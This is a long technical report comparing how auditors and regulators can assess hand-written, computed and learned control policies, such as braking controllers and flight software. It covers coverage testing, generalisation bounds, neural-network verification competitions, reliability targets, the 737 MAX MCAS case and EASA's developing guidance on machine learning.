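# Auditing hand-written and learned control policies in aviation, medicine, driving and trading

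## What is a control policy, and what does auditing one involve?

A control policy is the part of an automated system that turns what the system senses into what it does next. An insulin pump's policy takes in a glucose reading and outputs a dose. An autopilot's policy takes in attitude and airspeed and outputs movements of the control surfaces, and a trading program's policy takes in prices and holdings and outputs orders. Mathematically, a policy is a function from observations to actions, however it was produced. Engineers can write it as rules, an algorithm can calculate it from a model of the world, or a training procedure can fit it to data or simulated experience.

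Whether a policy was written by hand or learned matters to whoever has to approve it. Many current safety standards do not directly cover machine learning, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and the established ways of checking software depend on a specification written beforehand. An auditor is anyone outside the development team whose job is to establish what the policy will do, why it did what it did, and whether it meets its requirements. Auditability is how far an outsider can establish those things.

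### One braking task, three policies

Braking for a stopped obstacle is one of the simplest safety-critical tasks. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on mathematically checking neural networks, models it with only two numbers, the distance to the obstacle and the speed of the car. Every twentieth of a second the distance shrinks in proportion to the speed, and the speed drops in proportion to the braking. The car must stop before the distance reaches zero.

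A hand-written policy is one whose decision rules engineers wrote down. The shortest kind is a threshold. The baseline in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) divides distance by speed to get the time to collision, and brakes hard if it falls below 1.4 seconds. The 1.4 comes from a US highway agency's figure for emergency deceleration, 0.7 to 0.85 g. In *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019) wrote a more elaborate policy of about ten lines that predicts where a pedestrian will walk. If the probability of a collision exceeds 0.5, the program divides the time the car needs for braking by the time to collision, and it triggers an emergency stop when the ratio exceeds 0.99.

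The same team also produced a computed policy, which an algorithm calculates from a written model and a written list of penalties. They specified how the car and a pedestrian can move, what the sensors can see past a parked vehicle, and the penalties for hitting someone, for driving slowly and for intervening at all. They then divided the situation into about 1.5 million states by combining 29 car speeds, 5 positions in the lane, 27 by 11 pedestrian positions, 5 walking speeds and 7 headings. A standard algorithm estimated the long-run penalty for every action in every state, and the car picks the action with the lowest estimated penalty given where a pedestrian might be. The car slows down beside an obstacle that could hide a pedestrian because the model and the penalties imply it, although nobody wrote an instruction to do so.

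Training sets a learned policy's behaviour by adjusting numerical parameters. In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network by trial and error in a driving simulator. Its input is 15 numbers, which give the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position over the last five time steps. The network passes them through five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units and scores four options: no braking, or braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². The car applies the option with the best score. Counting the connections gives about 23,000 adjustable numbers, none of which means anything on its own. People still wrote the reward, which combines a penalty for braking that grows with the distance to the pedestrian and a penalty for a collision that grows with the speed of impact. Training did not settle at first because collisions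 were too rare to learn from. It settled after the team added a separate memory of collisions and replayed them repeatedly.

### Five questions for an auditor

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, split auditability into six separate tests for learned policies and found that passing one did not justify a claim about another. Five broader questions are enough to compare written and learned policies across industries: whether an outsider can read the logic, whether each behaviour traces to a requirement, whether the testing covers the behaviour, whether the developer can control a change, and whether an investigator can reconstruct an incident.

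An auditor can find the speed at which the 1.4-second rule fails by reading the rule and doing some arithmetic, without a test drive. A car that starts to brake 1.4 seconds from a stationary obstacle has 1.4*v* metres left, where *v* is its speed in metres per second, and needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop at deceleration *a*. It therefore stops in time only if *v* is below 2.8*a*. This limit is about 69 km/h at 0.7 g and about 84 km/h at 0.85 g, and any delay in the brakes lowers both figures.

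Hand-written rules do fail, even when they are readable. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, examined hand-written lists of forbidden requests that screen requests before a learned model in computer security. On five public sets of access policies, the lists would have blocked between 16% and 78% of everything the policies permit if deployed unchecked.

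Any single entry in the 1.5-million-state table is easy to read, but no one will read them all. A sensible auditor would instead read the model and the costs used to compute the table, then check the solver. A large network doesn't have even readable entries, and the National Academies' committee considered it impossible to inspect the internals for gaps and errors.

Traceability is a documented link from each requirement to the code and tests that fulfil it, and back again. The number 1.4 has such a link, to the highway agency's deceleration figure. Chae and colleagues' car stopped about 5 metres short of the pedestrian in most runs, although the safety distance in their set-up was 3 metres. The 5 metres came from the training and not from a requirement, and they suggest adjusting the reward to get a different distance. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, the European Union's aviation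 safety agency, EASA (2026), says that the usual flow-down from requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learned from data. The computed policy is partly traceable. Its slowing beside obstacles traces to the costs, but Schratter and colleagues picked the costs by searching for settings that gave no collisions and the highest average speed.

A control policy can pass many tests and still be unsafe. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) first proved which accelerations keep a car from hitting the one in front. They then trained a network with two layers of 16 neurons, which never crashed in 1,000 runs behind a hard-braking car. Next, a verification tool searched the whole input space for situations in which the network's choice breaks the proved condition, and found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours.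 Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. Only a small share of these crashes were artefacts of the simulator's coarse time steps.

The thousand clean runs had not started from any of the places that led to failure. The case also shows that a policy nobody can read can still be checked, at least while it is tiny. The search gave a far more complete answer about this network's behaviour than test runs could, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

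Controlling a change to a policy requires knowing what else changed with it. If an engineer raises 1.4 to 1.6 in the written rule, an auditor can work out exactly which situations now end in braking, but retraining a network may shift every weight. Liu trained eight networks per task that differed only in their random starting point. The rules Liu extracted from them overlapped substantially, but in new situations the networks chose the same action 51.4% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance.

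Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, saw something similar in a braking task where a policy controlled the middle car in a line of three. They used two standard training algorithms with the same reward. In one emergency, one of the resulting policies sped up briefly and then braked at full force, while the other slowed down through most of the manoeuvre. Both might be defensible, but approval of one would be poor evidence for approving the other. A developer can control when a policy changes by freezing its weights and giving the file a version number, but this doesn't control the effects of the change.

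Incidents involving learned policies are easier to reconstruct than the policies' reputation suggests. A frozen network given the same inputs produces the same output, so an investigator with a complete log can replay the event. Liu sealed the logs with a chain of cryptographic hashes and re-ran them to confirm that the record matched the run, but noted that this establishes what happened without explaining why. With the written rule, the investigator can also see the reason for the action, because the time to collision was 1.3 seconds, below the rule's threshold of 1.4. With the network, the investigator learns only that medium braking scored higher than hard braking. Replay requires a log, so an incident is harder to reconstruct with a hand-written controller that has no recorder than with a network that has one. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *prEN 18229-1* (2026), still out for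 comment, has a chapter on record-keeping that covers which events a system must be able to log.

### What a regulator can examine

A regulator can oversee a control policy without examining the policy itself. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* contrasts rules that prescribe a technology or a level of performance with rules that require a firm to plan for safety but let it choose how. For control policies, it helps to distinguish scrutiny of the development process, the finished product, the results in use, and the limits the system enforces while it runs.

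Examining the process means asking how the developer set requirements, reviewed code, chose data and planned tests. Coglianese gives "Engage in threat and risk analysis" as a typical command of this type. This approach is attractive because the regulator can check that the work took place without understanding the policy. Its weakness is that careful people can follow a good process and still produce a policy with 11,059 unsafe regions.

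Examining the product means reading the code or testing the car on a track, and a track test measures only what its designers thought of. In the pedestrian scenarios of Euro NCAP, a consumer car-safety programme, every crossing ends in a collision unless the car acts, so a car that crawled everywhere would do well. Schratter and colleagues added three scenarios in which the car should do nothing, to detect excessive caution.

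Results in use include crashes, false alarms and complaints. They are the most realistic evidence, but they arrive last because some of them are the harm that regulation exists to prevent. Limits enforced during operation range from a simple maximum dose or order size to a shield, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones. With these limits, the regulator examines the limit and may not examine the policy it constrains.

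The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* explains that prescribing exact behaviour suits risks that are stable and common to all firms. The risks of learned policies fit that description badly. A regulator who cannot say in advance what the inside of a good braking network looks like will probably rely on rules about process, results and limits instead.

### Assurance levels, operating conditions and safety cases

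An assurance level is a grade that sets how much evidence a component needs, according to the harm its failure could cause. One common scale has four safety integrity levels. In the National Academies' examples, traffic lights might need level 1 and the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft level 4. Higher levels require more redundancy, stricter design constraints and harder testing. EASA also considers how much users rely on a component, so a software tool may need no qualification of its own if its users fully and independently verify its output. By that logic, a braking policy that only warns the driver needs less evidence than one that replaces the driver. A learned policy that replaces a hand-written one needs the same assurance level, even if the usual evidence is unavailable, because its failure could cause the same harm.

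The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as road types, speeds and weather. Written rules have one too. By the arithmetic above, the 1.4-second rule is suited to speeds below about 69 km/h. The domain matters more for learned policies, because their behaviour outside the training conditions can be arbitrary. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) describes it as central to learning assurance, which is EASA's term for the trained-system equivalent of the evidence that developers of conventional software provide.

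An earlier network by Prebet and colleagues was trained in a simulator where the cars ahead rarely braked hard. When the car ahead did brake hard and the network's own car had the weakest brakes the specification allowed, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, all from starting points where timely braking would have prevented the crash. Writing down the domain is easier than telling whether the training data covered a new input, which existing methods have difficulty doing, according to the National Academies.

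A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the braking car, the top claim might be that it will not hit a stationary obstacle on dry roads below 50 km/h. Supporting claims would cover the sensor's range, the policy's choices and the brakes' force, each with its own evidence. Such an argument can fail where its claims connect. The case study that Prebet and colleagues worked on came with ready-made networks whose "brake" command did not match the written specification. The command lowered a target speed by one step, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. If the car was travelling at 10 with a target of 20, "brake" would lower the target to 15 and the car would still accelerate. Even a sound proof about the specification would not have applied to that car.

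### The two costs

The main questions when comparing regulators across these industries are what auditors lose when a policy is learned and how much performance everyone else loses when it is hand-written. EASA accepts that avoiding learned policies can reduce performance, and writes that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve.

The braking studies give a first idea of how much computed and learned policies improve on hand-written rules, though the advantage is easy to misjudge. In Schratter and colleagues' test scenarios, the hand-written rule had 3 collisions and 24 emergency stops at an average speed of 43.5 km/h. The computed policy had no collisions or emergency stops, at 30.2 km/h, and the two together had no collisions and 4 emergency stops, at 32.7 km/h. The computed policy thus made driving safer but considerably slower, and the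 team had tuned its cost function on the same scenarios that it reported. Wang and colleagues compared their learned policies with a formula that picks the least harmful constant deceleration. The learned policies did less harm on average at every spacing between cars that they tested. But the formula could not vary its braking, and Schratter and colleagues' rule could only make an emergency stop or do nothing. Some of the measured advantage may therefore come from finer control of the brakes, which engineers could also have written by hand.

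## Why does evidence about hand-written code not carry over to a trained network?

Engineers can rarely test a program on every input it might receive, so they show instead that each piece of code exists because of a requirement, and that tests derived from the requirements exercise each piece. This argument works because a programmer splits the possible inputs into cases and handles every input within a case in the same way, which means a few tests per case can stand for the rest. Most of the argument fails for a trained network because nobody wrote down any cases for it.

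### From requirement to coverage

A slightly longer version of the 1.4-second braking rule requires the car to brake if the camera confirms an obstacle and the time to collision is below 1.4 seconds, or if the driver presses the pedal. A designer assigns this requirement to a module, and a programmer writes it as one line, "(A and B) or C". A tester then uses the requirement, not the code, to choose inputs and expected results. Reviewers check each step against the one before, because each can introduce errors. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that in aviation this checking has to show that the software does what its developers intended and nothing else.

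Passing the tests is evidence only that the intended behaviour is there. To look for unintended behaviour, engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that ran during the requirement-based tests. Suppose the programmer left in a debugging switch, D, so that the line reads "(A and B) or C or D". No requirement includes D, so no test turns it on, and engineers see in the coverage analysis that it was never turned on. The team then has to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code should not be there.

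Coverage has several grades. Statement coverage means that every line has run at least once, which takes one test here. Decision coverage means that the whole expression has come out both true and false, which takes two. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, adds that each condition must be shown to matter by itself: two tests must differ in that condition alone and give different outcomes. DO-178B, the aviation guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues were explaining, demanded this only for software at the highest assurance level. Four tests achieve it for the braking rule:

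| Test | A: camera confirms obstacle | B: under 1.4 seconds | C: pedal pressed | Car brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

Only A changes between TTF and FTF, and the braking stops. Only B changes between TTF and TFF, and the braking stops again. Only C changes between TFF and TFT, and the braking starts. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, so these four tests are only a small reduction, but ten conditions have 1,024 combinations and MC/DC can need as few as eleven tests. NASA recommends the method where running every combination is impractical.

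MC/DC does not prove that the line is correct. Suppose the programmer had written "exclusive or" instead of "or", so that the car brakes only if exactly one of the two triggers is present. All four tests would still pass, with complete coverage. The fault appears only in the untested combination TTT, where the system has detected an imminent collision and the driver is also pressing the pedal, but the car does not brake. A reviewer would probably notice the mistake when reading the line, which is one reason engineers use coverage alongside review.

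### One test covers the whole network

The code that runs a typical network is short. For each layer it multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results and replaces negative sums with zero. The same few lines run for every input, so one test achieves statement coverage. The only decision that depends on the input is whether a sum is negative. In all but very small networks, a single input normally produces both negative and positive sums, so the same test achieves decision coverage. Since that decision has only one condition, the test also achieves MC/DC.

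A developer could therefore report complete coverage at the most demanding grade after one test. The report would be accurate about the code, but the weights determine how the car drives. Replacing them all with random numbers would make the car undrivable and leave the report unchanged.

Coverage testing loses most of its value when it is adapted to a network by treating each neuron as a decision and requiring tests in which it is on and tests in which it is off. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, and although many of them can't occur, far too many can to test them all. A few tests might switch every neuron both ways while reaching almost none of the patterns. A gap in this kind of coverage is also hard to act on. When condition D never came on, the team could ask which requirement it served, but neuron 212 has no requirement of its own. Neither does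 any single weight, because each weight contributes a little to the response to many different inputs. The team can trace a requirement to the training data and the reward, but not to particular neurons or weights.

### Fresh data and generalisation bounds

The most direct substitute for coverage is independent test data, meaning examples not used in training. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the tester can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any rate above 3/*n* would have produced no failures less than 5% of the time, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is lower.

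The 1,000 crash-free runs of Prebet and colleagues' car put an upper limit of 0.3% per run on its crash rate, but only for runs that start as those did. The same restriction holds for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that there was no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. A team can also spoil its test data by looking at the failures, retraining and testing on the same examples again, because those examples have then become part of the training.

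A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a network can do on new examples than on its training examples. In one of the simplest versions, with 95% confidence,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln *H* + 3) / 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of training examples and *H* is the number of different networks that training could have produced. The *H* is there because a procedure that can choose among many networks may find one that fits the examples by luck.

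A network the size of Chae and colleagues' braking policy, with about 23,000 weights of 32 bits each, could take 2 to the power of 736,000 forms, so ln *H* is about 510,000. If it were trained on a million labelled examples, the added term would be 0.5, which guarantees only that the error is at most 50 percentage points above the training error. Reducing the term to one percentage point would take about 2.6 billion training examples. With a million held-out examples, the margin is only about 0.12 percentage points, because the network was fixed before it was tested on them and the term no longer includes ln *H*.

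Newer bounds use subtler measures of complexity than the number of possible networks, and are often much tighter. They usually still assume that future cases come from the same source as the training examples. That assumption may not hold for a control policy, because its actions influence which situations come next. A tight bound would also limit only the average error, and a braking policy with a tiny average error can still fail every time in one rare situation.

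### Robustness tests

In a robustness test, the tester looks for failures near known examples by slightly changing an input that the network handles correctly and checking whether the output changes. The usual method uses the network's gradients to move towards the most damaging change, so it finds far more failures than random noise would. But finding no failures does not prove that there are none.

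An annual competition for network-checking tools shows how much gradient search can miss. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 60 questions in which the designers deliberately hid some failures from gradient search. A simple baseline tool that relies on gradient search found none of these failures, while the two strongest tools found 39 and 45. Failures in ordinary networks are probably easier for gradient search to find, but an auditor cannot easily tell how much easier.

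The changes in such tests are also small. In one of the competition's image sets, each pixel's brightness may change by one step out of 255. In another, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A policy that passes such a test is stable around the tested examples, but its outputs there might still be wrong. A car on the road will also meet much larger changes.

### Proofs about networks

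Formal verification replaces the search with a proof. The user specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the tool either proves that the condition holds for every input in the region or produces a counterexample. The leading tools calculate bounds layer by layer. For example, if two inputs each lie between 0 and 1, their difference lies between −1 and 1, and a neuron that takes this difference and replaces negative values with zero outputs a value between 0 and 1. The bounds become looser in deeper layers because the calculation keeps only part of the information about how the values depend on one another. When the final bounds are too loose to show whether the condition holds, the tool splits the region, or separates the cases where a neuron is on and off, and tries again on each part. Hard problems take so much computation because the tool has to split them repeatedly.

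In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It proved the condition in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The results for individual sets of networks vary a great deal:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
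| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to what a tool can prove about it. The classifier has 138 million parameters, but each of its 18 questions concerns small changes to one photograph. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but their arithmetic is more complicated, and the winning tool failed on more than a third of the questions about them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. That result deserves some caution because the designers had removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples, so a false proof would rarely be detected. The judges also penalised ACT for ten answers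 to other questions.

The safety certificates are the most encouraging row for an auditor of control policies. Each certificate is a network that marks out the states from which a controlled system stays safe, and the questions covered the entire permitted range of states. The winning tool proved six certificates correct and refuted the other six. Complete answers are possible because the tasks have only two to six input values. The competition also included five-input networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and three tools settled all 186 questions about them.

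Somebody also has to write down the condition to be checked. If the inputs are distance and speed, an engineer can require full braking for every combination inside a stated region. But if the input is a camera image, nobody can specify which grids of pixels contain a pedestrian, so the checks are limited to small changes to particular photographs. Littlewood and Strigini raised a related problem for ordinary programs, that a proof applies to a formal description and not to the real product. The car whose "brake" command could leave it accelerating is an example.

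Proving tools can also make mistakes. The judges penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers, and the winner for one. Vibecheck, which came second, settled 3,108 questions without a penalty, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. Rounding can also make tools disagree. On a set of 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, the winner reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. They must have disagreed about at least one question, but the judges penalised no one. It was presumably a borderline case, which the rules tolerate when a counterexample holds only to within a ten-thousandth. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that auditors would not have to trust the tool.

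### A billion hours

The best-known reliability target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the 3/*n* calculation, showing this from testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini estimated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the target would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That implies about 100 million flight hours over the fleet's whole working life, a thirtieth of the hours needed.

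The target of less than one failure in a billion hours applies to a failure condition of the system, such as losing control of the aircraft, not to the software alone. Littlewood and Strigini quote the requirement as "excluding software faults". Engineers calculate a failure rate for hardware from how often parts wear out and how many spares there are, but they assign software an assurance level instead. Nobody therefore has to show that a learned policy meets the target by itself. Software faults are still just as dangerous, and Littlewood and Strigini thought the exemption unreasonable wherever engineers otherwise quantify risk.

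The obvious shortcuts don't make the required testing practical. Butler and Finelli examined several in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Another idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the team would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

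Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that take inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that takes one input a month, and needs a tenth of a second to test on each, could reach the target in 16 days of testing. A flight controller takes ten or more inputs per second, so testing it at that rate would be no faster than running it in real time. By the same formula, a policy that chooses an insulin dose every five minutes would need about 380 years of testing on one computer, or under five months on a thousand. That is feasible in simulation, but the result would depend on how well the simulator reproduces patients, and successive doses for one patient are not independent trials.

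Running several versions and taking a vote is much less reliable if the versions tend to fail together. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, independently, and the system processes one input per second, the vote fails about once in 100 million hours. If the versions tend to fail together, the chance of failure in a given hour could be as high as 1%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would imply. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Networks trained on the same data will probably share blind spots too. Testing can't easily rule out shared failures, because one that occurs once in ten million hours would most likely not appear in a century of trials.

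### Written code does not reach the target either

Butler and Finelli, like Littlewood and Strigini, were writing about hand-written programs. Nobody has shown by testing that a conventional flight-control program fails less than once in a billion hours, so it would be inconsistent to reject a network only because nobody can show the same for it. Hayhurst and colleagues acknowledge that the usual statistical approaches to quality do not work for software, and say this contributes to the reliance on structural coverage. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends probabilistic testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that a useful reliability figure can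 be obtained in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

Certifiers of hand-written code rely largely on trust in the process that produced it. This trust is hard to justify statistically. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. Even this estimate holds only if the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure the resemblance.

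The reply is good, but it does not make the two kinds of policy equal. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that someone who wants assurance of a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million hours before the test begins. For hand-written code, that belief can rest on the readable logic, the links to requirements and the test coverage, although nobody can convert these into a failure rate. For a network, those grounds are mostly missing, and a record of good process is weaker evidence because one process can produce networks that act quite differently, as Liu's eight did.

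Evidence for a trained network can also be stronger than evidence for hand-written code. A proof over every possible state of a small trained controller is stronger evidence than MC/DC, which missed the faulty "exclusive or" in a rule with three conditions. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. That level of assurance may now be close for controllers with a few inputs and a precisely stated requirement, but it is still far off for a policy that steers by camera.

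## How do aviation regulators certify written and learned functions?

Testing alone cannot show that a flight-control program meets aviation's reliability target, so regulators ask for other evidence and scale it to the harm a failure could do. Before anyone looks at software, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they list a system's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or acted at the wrong moment. They rate the worst result on a scale from no safety effect to catastrophic, which usually means losing the aircraft. The rating largely determines the assurance level of the software that performs the function.

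### Levels A to E

DO-178C is the successor to the DO-178B guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues explained. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, call it the classic example of a standard that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept. It consists of objectives, and their number rises with the level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the level adds |
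|---|---|---|---|
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |
| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | 26 | Plans, written requirements, tests of the finished program against them, control of versions |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew, or injuries | 62 | Detailed requirements for the code, review of the code against them, statement coverage |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Decision coverage, checks that the design suits the computer it will run on |
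| A | Catastrophic | 71 | MC/DC, checks on machine code that doesn't trace to the source code |

Higher levels also require more of the checking to be independent, which means that someone other than the author does it.

The requirements increase most between level D and level C. At level D the developer tests the finished program against its requirements, and none of the 26 objectives calls for a review of the source code. At level C engineers must also provide evidence about the code itself. They have to break the requirements down until a programmer can code from them, link each piece of code to a requirement, and measure which lines the tests ran. A neural network can meet most of level D in the ordinary way, because the objectives largely don't depend on how the program works inside. Level C is harder to apply because individual weights don't serve particular requirements, and a single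 test can run every line of the network's code, so line coverage shows little about how thoroughly the network was tested. So far, regulators have accepted learned functions below level C and are still debating how to handle level C.

### MCAS, a written rule that failed

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. To compensate, Boeing added a written rule to the flight-control computer, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle between the wing and the airflow exceeded a threshold while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, the computer tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It could tilt the tail by 2.5 degrees at about 0.27 degrees per second, so a full movement took just over nine seconds. If the pilots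 trimmed the nose back up, the computer waited five seconds and then, if the measured angle was still high, pushed it down again.

MCAS took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, one sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the other read about 15, and 157 people died. The software did what its specification required on both flights. Anyone who read the rule could have worked out in a few minutes what a stuck sensor would do.

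The failure was in the hazard assessment. Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. That version activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. To extend it to low speeds in 2016, Boeing dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit about fourfold. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. A faulty sensor also sets off the stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the real crews had to find the cause among several alarms. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee,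 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

The rules for large aircraft don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating for MCAS would have ruled out relying on one sensor. In 2019, a panel of regulators from several countries, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the certification documents submitted to the FAA never described MCAS as one complete function. The FAA had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees and knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

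Reviewers can compare readable code with its requirement, but in this case the requirement was wrong. The danger also depended on how quickly a startled crew would react, which is not in the code. Readability was more useful afterwards, because engineers could say exactly which behaviours had to change. In the version that the FAA approved in November 2020, the computer compares both sensors, ignores them if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, and acts only once each time the angle rises. A neural network in the same role would have needed the same hazard assessment, including the same assumption about pilots' reactions. The extra evidence that regulators now want about how networks are trained would not have caught the mistake.

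### Assurance on the learning

EASA chose to write general guidance before approving particular systems. Its concept papers set objectives for developers. These are not law, but EASA can apply them to individual projects through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the head of EASA's AI programme, who describes a change from conventional methods "towards an assurance on the learning".

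In conventional development, engineers work down from requirements for the aircraft to requirements for one program, then back up through tests of the program, the system and the aircraft. Diagrams show this process as a V. In a joint project in 2020, EASA and the company Daedalean adapted this process to machine learning as a W, with two Vs in sequence. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, the team begins the first V by turning the requirements into a description of the images it needs, including the runways, weather and light they should cover. It then collects and labels the images, trains the network, and tests it on images kept aside. In the second V, the team converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verifies it there. The team verifies the network again because it trains on powerful machines with different software, and the converted network may behave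 slightly differently from the trained one.

Developers must set requirements for the data, including correct labels, and check the data against them. They must measure the network's performance on independent data, quantify how well it generalises, and show that conversion did not degrade its performance. They must also document the whole process so that an auditor can trace a given version of the network to the data and training run that produced it.

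The demand to quantify generalisation is hard to meet. A large set of held-out examples can give a narrow margin for the average error, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that EASA's objectives also include stable behaviour across the whole operational design domain, including rare cases, and that no finite set of tests can establish this. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to combine varied tests with theoretical analysis. MLEAP, a research project under the EU's Horizon Europe programme, has investigated practical ways to do this.

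Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first consider only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and only where no part of the learned component needs level A or B. A developer can't claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. These demands may be steering some developers away from machine learning. In Issue 2 of its concept paper, from 2024, EASA said that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based methods, in which a program reasons from facts and rules that people wrote.

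EASA took the first step from guidance to law in November 2025, when it published a proposal called NPA 2025-07 in response to the EU AI Act. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. It applies to supervised learning, where the training examples come with correct answers, and to unsupervised learning, where they do not, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA plans to cover reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind Chae and colleagues' braking network, later. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

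### Reinforcement learning enters the guidance

The proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper is more relevant to control policies. EASA (2026) released it in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds coverage of reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be somewhere else or absent.

EASA grades AI systems by how much authority people give them, separately from the assurance level. At Level 1, the system assists and a person decides. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but a person can always override it. At Level 3, the system has full authority. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters, describes two forms of Level 3. In 3A, a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert. In 3B, nobody is involved, and an independent "operational oversight system" is supposed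 to monitor the system in a person's place.

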